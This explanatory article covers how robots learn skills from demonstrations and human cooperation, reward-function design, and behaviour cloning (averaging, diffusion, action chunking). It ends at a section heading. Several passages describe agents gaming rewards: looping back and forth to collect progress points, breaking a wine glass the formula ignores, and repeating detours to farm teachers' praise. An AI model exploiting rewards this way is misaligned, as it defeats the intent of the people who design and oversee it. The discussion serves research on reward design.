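# Learning from demonstration and programming by cooperation: how agents learn skills from people, and why the skills transfer poorly to new situations

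## What are learning from demonstration and programming by cooperation?

Learning from demonstration is a set of methods for teaching an agent a skill from recorded examples of a person, or another expert, doing the task. In programming by cooperation, the agent learns a skill by working with a person who directs, corrects or judges it during the task. Most of the work on both comes from robotics. Calinon explains in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* (2019) that learning from demonstration aims to let novices program robots by showing them what to do, as people already do with each other.

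### The basic terms

A robot arm that puts a cup on a shelf can illustrate the basic terms. The arm stands on a kitchen counter, with a gripper at its end and sensors in its joints, and a camera films the counter from above. The arm and its control program together are the agent, a system that takes in information and acts on it.

The state is the whole physical situation at one moment, including where the cup stands, how high the shelf is, how much the cup weighs, and the angle of every joint. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here a camera image and the joint angles. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write the observation as a function of the state, and this function can leave out information. For example, a light cup and a heavy one may give the same image, even though they are different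 states and may need different handling. An action is a command to the motors, such as a small turn of each joint or "close the gripper". The action changes the state, the sensors deliver a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent places the cup on the shelf or drops it.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, write it as a function π: X → Y, where X is the information available to the agent and Y is the set of actions. The policy can respond only to information in X. If X contains only the time since the start, a robot arm picking up a cup repeats one fixed motion and misses if someone moves the cup. If X includes the camera image, the policy can in principle respond to the move.

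A reward function is a formula that scores states or actions, and training pushes the agent towards the highest total score. For the cup, it might give a point when the cup stands upright on the shelf and take points away for dropping it. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error against such a score. Learning from demonstration needs no hand-written score, and Ravichandar and colleagues find it most compelling where people can show the ideal behaviour but can neither script it nor write it down as a reward. The learner may use the recordings to extract a policy, a reward function that fits what the demonstrator did, or a plan made of ordered steps. The most direct way to learn a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains it to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation.

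The field has many names. "Programming by demonstration" appeared in software research in the mid-1980s, for systems in which a user carries out a series of operations and the computer repeats them on other data. A macro recorder is the simplest case. The practice is older in robotics, where Billard and co-authors, in a 2008 handbook chapter, put its start about 30 years earlier. An operator moved the robot through a series of poses, and the controller played them back. This worked on assembly lines where every part was identical. It was no longer enough once products came in variants or manufacturers wanted to reuse a program on another robot, so the question of generalisation is nearly as old as the method. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, list about a dozen further names, including imitation, mimicry and learning by watching, and find that authors use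 them inconsistently.

### Recording a demonstration

Guiding the arm by hand is called kinesthetic teaching. The teacher holds the arm and moves it to grip the cup and carry it to the shelf, while the robot's own sensors record joint angles and torques. This needs no extra equipment and little training, but the recordings often need smoothing, even when an expert made them. Ravichandar and colleagues also note that the technique suits arms much better than legged robots or robotic hands.

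In teleoperation, the teacher steers the robot through a device such as a joystick or a virtual-reality controller. Another common device is a "leader" arm, often a small copy of the robot's arm, whose movements the robot follows joint by joint. The teacher need not be in the same room, and the technique also works for humanoids and underwater robots. However, it requires an interface that takes time to learn. Chernova and Thomaz treat hand guiding as a variant of teleoperation because in both the robot makes the movement and records it with its own sensors.

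In passive observation, the teacher can also just put the cup on the shelf while a camera, or a suit with motion sensors, records the movement. This takes the teacher almost no effort, but it makes the learning algorithm's task much harder, because somebody has to build or train a translation from human movements to movements the robot can make. Fast motion and objects that hide one another from the camera add to the difficulty.

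These options trade volume of data against closeness to the robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges current sources of training data as a pyramid. At the top are recordings from real robots. The robot that produced them can execute the recorded actions directly, but each hour of recording requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Next come recordings from handheld, robot-style grippers, which people use to pick things up in ordinary homes without a robot present. Below that are first-person and third-person videos of people at work, then simulation, and at the base general images and text from the web, which contain no robot actions. Among the real-robot datasets, DROID, recorded with virtual-reality controllers, holds about 76,000 demonstrations and 350 hours, and Open X-Embodiment pools 2.4 million recordings from 22 types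 of robot.

The way a demonstration is recorded can create a mismatch between teaching and use. In one setup, the operator steers the robot's arm by a handle at its end, so the operator's hand may appear in the training images but not when the robot works alone. Ye and colleagues call this a visual distribution shift, though they also cite evidence that models can learn to accommodate such differences during pretraining. Chernova and Thomaz describe a less obvious mismatch, in which the teacher acts on something outside the robot's view, such as a second cup behind the camera, and the recording contains an action with no apparent reason in the robot's observations. A few researchers have dealt with this by having the teacher steer while looking only at the robot's camera picture.

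### The correspondence problem

A human arm and a robot arm differ in their joints, reach and strength, and a two-fingered gripper cannot hold a cup the way a hand does. The correspondence problem is deciding which robot movement counts as "the same" as a given human one. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, show that the problem arises even between two people. If a woman facing you raises her left arm, the matching movement could be raising your left arm or, as in a mirror, your right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, tearing it open may or may not count as copying her. The match is even looser when dolphins imitate people. In the experiments that Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cite, a person's legs correspond to the dolphin's tail.

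They also give a formal version. Write y for a state of the demonstrator and t for a sequence of the demonstrator's actions, and write x and s for the imitator's. A correspondence consists of a set Φ of matched pairs of states and a set Ψ of matched pairs of action sequences, and it has to satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ,

where xs is the state that results from carrying out s in state x. In words, matching actions from matching starting points must lead to matching results. The imitator divides the demonstration into k steps and looks for actions of its own that make the total mismatch, the sum of d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)) over the steps, as small as possible.

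How the robot imitates depends heavily on d, the measure of mismatch. If d compares only actions, the robot arm may copy the sweep of the person's elbow but miss the shelf. If d compares only states and k = 1, the cup has to end up on the shelf, but any path will do, including one that pours out the coffee. The designer has to choose what d compares, and a correspondence that works for one behaviour may work badly for another.

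Hand guiding largely avoids the problem because the recorded movements are the robot's own. The problem returns when people demonstrate without a robot. For example, a person can easily wave a handheld gripper faster than a motor can follow. To address this, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) proposes combining a hand-mounted device with feedback to the demonstrator and an estimate of whether a real robot could execute the motion. The problem is greater with plain video of people. According to *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), simple imitation fails there because people and robots look and move differently.

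### Keeping the person in the loop

With all these recording methods, the teacher is no longer needed once the recording is done. Chernova and Thomaz write that researchers typically collect the demonstrations in one batch and run the learning algorithm later.

The phrase "programming by cooperation" comes from Boucher and Dominey's *Programming by Cooperation* (2006). The paper presents a model in which a machine learns new behaviours through cooperative interaction with a human user, and it places that interaction "at the heart of the learning". Over time, the robot's behaviour improves and the interaction becomes smoother. Boucher and Dominey tested the model in two experiments on sequences that combine perception and movement. The phrase is not a standard term in robotics, but it is convenient for any method in which the behaviour develops during the joint task. The idea is older than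 the phrase, since Breazeal and colleagues (2004) had already described Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned a task from a person's gestures and speech and then carried it out with that person. Dominey (2009) later applied the approach to a cooperative assembly task that a user teaches by spoken command.

In the kitchen, the arm might already have a few ready-made movements, such as grasping, lifting and placing. The person says "take the cup", sees the gripper come in too low, says "higher", and then "put it on the shelf". The system stores the corrected sequence, perhaps with a note that the person opens the cupboard door and the robot does the rest. The person can also teach by judging what the robot does. In what Chernova and Thomaz call learning from critique, the robot practises while the person signals good and bad behaviour, in one set-up with a hand-held remote.

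The two methods therefore differ in when the person contributes and in what the data contain. Somebody who records demonstrations has to guess beforehand which situations the robot will face, while somebody who works alongside it can correct mistakes as they happen but has to be there. The line between the methods is not sharp, and the experiments in *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?* used both. The teacher first demonstrated a skill to a small humanoid robot while wearing motion sensors, then refined the result step by step by moving the robot's arms.

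### What can change between scenarios

No teacher can show the right behaviour for every situation, so Chernova and Thomaz consider the ability to generalise critical. A scenario is one combination of scene, objects, starting positions, instruction, robot and partner in which the agent does the task. Generalisation means succeeding in scenarios that the teaching did not include.

Gao and colleagues name 22 ways in which a robot's task can vary. They change one thing about a base task and classify the change by how it affects the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the starting images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be more than one of these. The table below sorts the variations into broader groups, applies them to the cup, and adds the human partner.

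| What varies | In the cup task | Does the right movement change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | The cup is red, or the kitchen is darker | No |
| Position | The cup stands further left, or the shelf is higher | Yes |
| Object | A wide bowl takes the cup's place | Usually |
| Instruction | "Place the cup on the shelf", or "put the cup in the sink" | Only if the goal changes |
| Dynamics (how things respond to force) | The cup is heavier or more slippery | Often, and the camera may give no sign of it |
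| Robot | A different arm or gripper | Yes |
| Partner | Another person hands over the cup, from the other side | Usually |

Gao and colleagues don't include the partner in their list, which is understandable because they study policies that receive images and an instruction and then act alone. In a cooperative task, though, the person is as much a part of the situation as the shelf. Even recorded demonstrations depend on who gave them, as Ravichandar and colleagues note, though they add that people differ less from one another than robots do, at least physically.

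Performance also depends on how much a new scenario differs from the ones used in teaching. Suppose the teacher records 200 demonstrations with the cup at various spots on a tray. A cup at a 201st spot on the tray is a new sample of a familiar scenario, but a cup at the far end of the counter, a bowl, or a different kitchen is a new kind of scenario. The difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. An arm that succeeds at every spot on the tray may still fail just past the tray's edge, so a high success rate on the tray is weak evidence that the arm will succeed elsewhere in the kitchen.

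Real datasets rarely have such a clear boundary. Gao and colleagues observe that with a very large dataset, it can be hard to say how far a given task goes beyond the data. A similar difficulty arises in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), in which a robot received one demonstration and then practised alone by reinforcement learning. Practice reliably improved the robot's performance within a narrow range of behaviour around the demonstration, but qualitatively new behaviours remained much harder. The researchers leave open what should count as a distinct mode of behaviour, and therefore how many demonstrations a task needs.

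A common criticism of both methods is that they generalise poorly, meaning that a skill works where it was taught but degrades when the scene, object, instruction or partner changes. Using the example of a laundry-folding robot, Gao and colleagues write that manipulation policies cannot yet reliably handle unseen clothes in new homes. This claim is about reliability, so it allows for partial successes. In an example from Billard and co-authors, a robot that had learned to move a chess piece repeated the skill when the piece started in a different position.

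Any test of whether learned skills transfer poorly has to specify what changed in the new situation. If only the lighting changed, the old movement is still correct, and a failure means that the policy depends on something irrelevant to the task. A higher shelf is a harder test, because the arm needs a movement that may not occur in any recording. Cooperation complicates the test, because a person who corrects the robot in a new kitchen may be supplying the adjustment that the stored skill lacks. To measure how well the skill itself transfers, an experimenter would have to count the corrections or withhold them.

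## When is teaching an agent preferred to writing a reward function?

People mainly teach a robot when they can't write a good reward function, or when learning from one would take too much practice. Otherwise, a reward function would save most of the time a person spends recording demonstrations or standing beside the robot to correct it, because the robot could practise alone and use the function to score its attempts.

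### What a reward function has to contain

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the total score of one attempt as

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where τ is the attempt, a sequence of states s and actions a, and R is the reward for a single step. If people agree that one attempt is better than another, the better one should have the higher total. To get there, the designer has to name everything that matters, find a way to measure each item, and combine the measurements into one number. For a car, the items include progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, comfort and the effects on people outside the car. The weights also depend on whose interests count for how much, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators may disagree about that.

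The cup task looks much easier. A plausible reward would be:

- 10 points when the cup stands upright on the shelf, which ends the attempt;
- 1 point for every 10 centimetres that the cup moves closer to the shelf;
- minus 5 points for dropping the cup, which also ends the attempt.

If the shelf is 50 centimetres away, a clean attempt earns 15 points. An arm that repeatedly carries the cup 20 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres back earns 2 points per round, because moving back loses no points. After eight rounds it has 16 points and can keep going. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common loophole, in which an agent circles to collect points for progress and never reaches its goal. Deducting a point for every 10 centimetres of retreat would close the loophole, since each round would then earn zero points.

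The arm can also earn its 15 points by pushing a wine glass off a crowded shelf to make room for the cup. The formula has no term for wine glasses, so breaking one doesn't lower the score. The designer can add a term, but would then also have to account for plates and anything else that might be on a shelf in another kitchen.

Even with a complete list, the weights can be badly wrong. Knox and colleagues test them by looking for the probability of success p at which a risky attempt is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

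G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(failure).

For the cup, doing nothing earns 0 and success earns 15. A drop halfway earns 2.5 points for progress and loses 5, for a total of −2.5. The equation gives p = 1/7, so an arm that drops six cups out of seven scores as well as one that leaves the cup alone. For an owner who would accept one broken cup in a hundred, the penalty would have to be about 1,490 points instead of 5. With a penalty that large, the arm can learn early in training, when it still drops most cups, that not moving scores best. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

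The researchers applied the same tests to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine was written for a setting where crashes matter less, a racing video game.

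A reward function can also fail to transfer. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers make sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they think of. In a new scenario, such as unfamiliar terrain, maximising the same reward may produce something nobody wanted. They propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and act cautiously where that evidence is lacking. Rewards are also hard to check, because there is usually no correct version to compare them with. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks, and the researchers had to evaluate them by counting violations such as collisions and driving off the track.

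### Sparse rewards and the cost of practice

One way to avoid loopholes is to reward only the outcome, with 1 point for a cup on the shelf and 0 for everything else. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Allievi, Stone and colleagues, 2023) notes that rewards which match the true goal exactly are often this sparse, and hard to learn from. An arm that starts with random movements will almost never put a cup on a shelf. A near miss scores 0 like any other failure, so the arm can't tell which attempts came closer.

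Most designers therefore add rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 did so, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. These additions are usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed such a guarantee.

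In practice, designers write a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, and adjust the weights. All eight of the driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Allievi and colleagues found that a reward tuned like this can overfit to the learning algorithm used and may work badly with another.

Each adjustment to a reward function requires a new round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that automate this loop. In one example, a simulated arm has to press a button. A language model wrote eight candidate rewards, and the system trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, although all eight rewards had passed the initial checks. A simulator can run many copies of a scene at once and reset them instantly. A real arm that receives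 ten commands a second would need about 28 hours for a million steps, or more than nine days for all eight candidates, plus the time someone spends resetting the scene.

Writing a reward function can also take a lot of an expert's time. The 2009 position paper *Encoding Intelligent Agents for Uncertain, Unknown, and Dynamic Tasks* describes Crandall, Goodrich and Lin's attempt to build an agent for a maze game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. Standard reinforcement learning was slow and learned to exploit, which led to low scores. After several rounds of adjustment, they realised that they didn't understand the game well enough and built an interface so that they could play it themselves. They eventually got a good agent, but considered the return on their effort low. They expect that involving the user throughout learning would have been much quicker, but acknowledge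 that they haven't proved it.

### Which method suits which task

The choice between teaching an agent and writing a reward function depends largely on whether the person can do the task, whether they can judge the result, and whether they can write the goal down.

| Can do it | Can judge it | Can write the goal down | What fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Demonstration | Folding laundry |
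| Yes, but details come up along the way | Yes | No | Cooperation | Unloading a dishwasher into one family's cupboards |
| No | Yes | No | Ranking the agent's attempts | Steering a swarm of robots |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reward function | Throwing a ball as far as possible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Whichever is cheaper | Pressing a button |

The laundry row is the kind of case in which Ravichandar and colleagues find demonstration most compelling. The dishwasher example comes from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020), which argues that untrained users cannot be expected to revise a reward repeatedly, and that full demonstrations are often a burden and may contain more than the robot needs. If the robot already knows how to carry bowls, pointing at the right drawer may be enough.

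Woodward and colleagues trained two simulated agents together to collect objects. Only one of them knew which kind of object to collect, and the other had to work it out by watching. The researchers then replaced the knowing agent with a person. People scored significantly higher with the trained assistant than alone, without giving it a reward or demonstrations. Cooperation spared users from writing a reward function, but the researchers still had to write one for the training in simulation. This was easy for the task they chose, where each object was worth plus or minus one point.

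Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, adds that a designer may be unable to set the goal, because a product may go to many people with different preferences or meet tasks that nobody foresaw. The goal then has to come from the user. But Cederborg also warns against treating a user's approval as a score to maximise. In one experiment he describes, an agent moved to a bad location and then took a series of good steps back to where it had started. Human teachers tended to praise the return more than they blamed the detour, so an agent that maximised their feedback would gain by repeating the trip. The cup formula has the same loophole, but here it came from feedback that people gave with a button. Cederborg prefers to interpret praise as referring to the action just taken, which gives the agent no reason to go round in circles.

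### A swarm nobody can demonstrate

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses a swarm of robots as its motivating case. The expert wants a certain behaviour from the group, such as spreading evenly over a field, but each robot needs its own policy. It is unclear what reward an individual robot should get for the group's behaviour, and nobody can demonstrate being one member of a swarm. The paper also rules out simulators because they are too inaccurate and require too much computation. The expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

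Their method learns a policy from such rankings by repeating a cycle. The robot carries out a policy, the expert compares the attempt with the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of what the expert likes and chooses a new policy to try. To describe an attempt, the system groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time spent in each as a list of numbers u. The estimated value of the attempt is the weighted sum ⟨w, u⟩. The system chooses the weights w so that, as far as possible, attempts the expert preferred get higher values. The expert therefore doesn't have to name and measure the relevant features or set their weights, as someone writing a reward by hand would.

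Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard simulated problems rather than on a swarm. The problems were driving a car to the top of a mountain and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, with a fixed rule in place of a human expert. They compared learning from rankings with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car, while learning from rankings took about 15 rounds to catch up on both. A demonstration was therefore useful when available, but a couple of dozen better-or-worse answers could replace it. Real experts are less consistent than a fixed rule, and the researchers left the effect of unreliable rankings to later work.

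### Where a reward function is the better choice

Writing a reward function may take less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations when the goal is easy to measure and there is an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. A sensor can register whether someone has pressed a button, and a tape measure shows how far a ball flew. In simulation, the robot can fail millions of times with little consequence.

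Rewards also allow a robot to do better than its teacher. Cederborg gives the example of a person who shoots at a basketball hoop and usually misses. If success means reproducing what the demonstrator did, the robot should miss too, even if it could score every time. Similarly, a robot with a stronger arm than its teacher could learn to throw a ball farther than the teacher can if it were rewarded for distance rather than for copying the throw.

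This argument is stronger against plain copying than against demonstrations in general. Cederborg also cites a learner that started from human demonstrations and learned to fly a helicopter better than a human. Such a learner has to extract, for example, the goal behind the teacher's movements rather than the exact movements.

Rewards also have an advantage when robots must coordinate, because one teacher would otherwise have to demonstrate for several bodies at once. But rewards for coordination are hard to write too, and the developers of simulated tasks have often written them poorly. In *CRAFT*, Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025) trained robots on three such tasks with the simulators' own rewards, and the robots succeeded less than 2% of the time on each. In two of the tasks, a pair of four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate without colliding, or use a seesaw so that one could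 reach a platform. In the third, two arms had to lift a pot and keep it level.

### Rewards written by language models

In CRAFT, a language model splits the task into subtasks and writes reward code for each one. After training, a second model that can also process images checks the robots' behaviour and suggests changes if they failed. In one attempt at the pot task, the arms kept the pot level but hardly raised it. The second model identified the reward for lifting as too weak, and the system raised its weight from 80 to 200, halved the weight for balance and changed how the formula scored height. The next policy lifted the pot to the required 5 centimetres.

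With these rewards, success rose to 78% at the gate, 59% on the seesaw and 95% with the pot. These figures average the best three of five runs, so a typical run would do worse. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model revises rewards without splitting up the task, did about as well at the gate but reached only 15% on the seesaw and 41% with the pot. Choi and colleagues also put the gate policy on two real robots without further training, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs (65%).

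A language model makes it easier to specify a goal, since the user can describe it in words, but somebody still has to judge the result. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched policies trained on model-written rewards and compared their ratings with the official scores. The ratings and scores agreed fairly well for simple handling tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Nine humanoid policies scored above 75% on walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned similar scores, which showed that the official rewards were at fault. A simulated arm that scratched a patient's itch scored well while pressing with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two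 raters are very few, but adding more would not have solved this problem, because force is invisible on video.

All these rewards were written for one task in one setting. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tested whether a reward also works in scenarios its author never saw. It used two families of simulated tasks, Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen, and SMAX, in which a team of units fights a computer-controlled enemy. For each family, a language model was given three development scenarios. It could read their source code and training records, write analysis programs, and test draft rewards in trial training runs. In one kitchen, its analysis showed that the cooks never used the second pot, and it wrote a reward under which they used both.

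The model produced six candidate rewards per family. A fixed rule selected the one with the largest average improvement over the simulator's default reward on the development scenarios. Urgun then froze the code and used it to train new policies, from random starting points, on two scenarios per family that the model had not seen. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

| Held-out scenario | Measure | Default reward | Frozen new reward |
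| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen divided by a counter | Score, default = 100 | 100 | 158 |
| Kitchen with a central counter | Score, default = 100 | 100 | 153 |
| 10 soldiers against 11 | Battles won | 27% | 96% |
| 10 random units against 10 | Battles won | 75% | 84% |

The reward carried over, at least between related scenarios in the same simulator. A reward that Urgun developed for comparison, with a method modelled on Eureka, did not carry over as well. It won only 71% of the battles with random units, less than the default. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Urgun ran only one search per method, so a lucky search could account for part of the difference, and he had looked at one of the held-out battles in pilot runs. In the kitchens, he also kept the default reward's hints at full strength throughout training instead of fading them out as usual, which may have made the default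 look weaker than it is.

Only the reward transferred in this experiment. Every policy trained from scratch in its new scenario for about five million steps, which would take a real arm nearly six days at ten commands a second. The reward code also reads the simulator's exact state, which would require installing sensors in a real kitchen. Reusing the reward saves the designer from writing a new one for each kitchen, but the robot still has to learn the skill there, whereas a policy learned from demonstrations is at least meant to work without further training.

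## How does an agent learn to copy demonstrated actions?

In behaviour cloning, an agent learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation, using recorded pairs of observations and actions as training examples. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) points out that this can be very efficient, because the agent doesn't have to discover good actions by trial and error. By the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau had used the method to train a neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver.

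### Behaviour cloning step by step

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model, choosing a loss function (a formula for how wrong a prediction is) and minimising the loss. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues used this procedure to teach a pair of robot arms tasks such as pushing a battery into a remote control.

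To collect the data, an operator moved two small leader arms, and two larger arms followed. Fifty times a second, the system stored an observation and an action. The observation was four camera images and the joint positions of the larger arms, and the action was the joint positions of the leader arms. Using the leader arms' positions as the action matters when a gripper presses on something, because the larger arm then lags behind the leader, and the size of the gap determines how hard the motors push. Each demonstration took 8 to 14 seconds and produced 400 to 700 observation-action pairs, so fifty demonstrations gave 20,000 to 35,000 pairs from about ten minutes of recording.

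The model was a neural network with about 80 million adjustable numbers, together written θ. Its output for one time step was 14 numbers, seven for each arm and its gripper. In general, training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(aᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)),

where N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took there, π_θ(oᵢ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ measures the difference between the two. *Ratatouille* (2025), which applies the method to robots that drive among pedestrians, gives the two usual choices of ℓ. For continuous actions such as joint positions, it is the squared error ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖². For a choice from a fixed list, it is −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's choice. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

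Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of pairs and changes θ slightly to lower that loss. Training took Zhao and colleagues about five hours on one graphics card. They then picked the version of the model with the lowest error on demonstrations held back from training. After training, the model receives the current observation, predicts an action and sends it to the motors, then repeats this with the next observation.

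The loss measures how closely the agent's actions match the recorded ones, which is only indirectly related to success. A 3-millimetre error adds the same amount to the loss whether the gripper is in mid-air or at the battery slot, but it ruins the attempt only at the slot.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose a vase stands between the cup and the shelf. In half of the recordings the arm passes 10 centimetres to the left of the vase's centre, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. Write a for the predicted sideways position, with left as −10 and right as +10. If the observations before the detour are the same, the average squared error is

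½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100.

This loss is smallest at a = 0, which sends the cup straight into the vase. Passing safely on the right gives a loss of 200, twice as much. More recordings with the same split don't help, because the mean of the demonstrated actions always minimises squared error. Absolute error, which Zhao and colleagues found more precise, doesn't solve the problem either. It is 10 for every a from −10 to +10, so hitting the vase gets the same score as avoiding it.

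One remedy is to divide the range of positions into bins and have the model assign a probability to each. It can then give the left and right bins 50% each and the middle none. But wide bins make movements imprecise, and a policy that chooses a bin independently at every step may go left, then right, then left again.

### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a technique from image generation that draws a sample from the whole range of demonstrated actions. In training, the program takes a demonstrated action sequence A, adds random noise ε, and has a network estimate the noise from the result. The network also receives the observation O and a number k for the noise level. The loss is

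‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. To produce an action, the policy starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats until a clean action sequence is left. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only 10 rounds in use, which took a tenth of a second.

Flow matching replaces this series of corrections with a path from noise to action. For a number λ between 0 and 1, training mixes the two as A_λ = λA + (1 − λ)ε. The network v_θ learns the direction from the noise to the action by minimising the average of

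‖v_θ(A_λ, O, λ) − (A − ε)‖².

When the policy runs, it draws noise at λ = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until λ = 1. *AdaVLA* (2026) tries to speed up this process, starting from a baseline of 10 steps.

Both losses are squared errors, so the network still predicts an average, but it averages the possible directions from one noisy point. With the vase, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the network has learned the directions perfectly, and the policy takes four steps. If the noise starts 3 centimetres right of centre, the successive positions are 2.3, 1.8, 2.7 and 10 centimetres. Early on, both routes are about equally likely, so the average direction moves the point towards the middle. By the last step, a point on the right almost certainly belongs to a recording that passed on the right, so the predicted direction leads there. A start 3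 centimetres to the left ends at −10 in the same way. Half of all attempts pass on each side, and practically none hit the vase.

Chi and colleagues observed this behaviour in a task called Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round either side of the block. Their policy used both sides about equally often and kept to one side during each attempt. An earlier method that used bins failed to settle on a side. However, sampling requires the network to run several times per prediction. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting the sampling from the actions the robot has just carried out instead of from noise.

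Researchers disagree about how often averaging causes trouble in practice. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared flow matching with plain squared error on 28 common benchmarks, using the same networks for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. They also replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two separate routes, this should have brought the collisions back. But the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. Even where the policy could go around the block equally well on either side, all their samples went the same way, unlike those of Chi and colleagues.

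Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage on precise tasks to computing the action in several stages, with noise added during training. A policy with only two such stages, and no random sampling when it runs, did about as well as flow matching. The vase example still holds when observations are identical, but two camera images almost never are, so a network can probably link each route to some small difference, such as where the arm started. The benchmarks may also contain few real ties. A large dataset from many operators could contain more, so sampling could still be useful.

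### Predicting several actions at once

Nearly all recent robot policies use action chunking, which means predicting the next k actions from one observation. The model learns

π_θ(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ)

instead of π_θ(aₜ | oₜ), and the robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the next prediction. A chunk that passes the vase on the left does so from beginning to end.

Chunks also help with pauses. If the operator stopped for a second before gripping the cup, the recording contains 50 nearly identical observations, each paired with the action "stay where you are". A policy that predicts one step at a time can copy this and never move again. A chunk longer than the pause includes the movement that follows it.

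Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length k on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% at k = 1 to 44% at k = 100, which is two seconds of movement, and declined slightly for longer chunks. The robot ignores new observations while it carries out a chunk, so it will miss a cup that somebody moves. Chi and colleagues therefore have the robot execute only part of each predicted sequence, and executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. Zhao and colleagues instead have the policy predict a new chunk at every step and average all its predictions for the current moment.

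Researchers agree less on why chunking works. Zhao and colleagues argue that making fewer decisions reduces compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each one leads the robot into less familiar situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a related argument from control theory, that chunking makes the learned behaviour more stable.

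Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations on 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. They found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one, which is consistent with people reacting with a delay. The researchers then ran a policy that predicted a single action at each step from an old observation. It did at least as well as chunking, so carrying out a whole sequence of actions from one observation was not necessary in those tests.

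On other tasks, a fixed delay did not perform as well as chunking, but a randomly varying delay did, both in simulation and on real robots. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking model works like a group of k predictors, each using an observation of a different age, and that such a group is more robust than any single predictor.

### Smooth models of a few demonstrations

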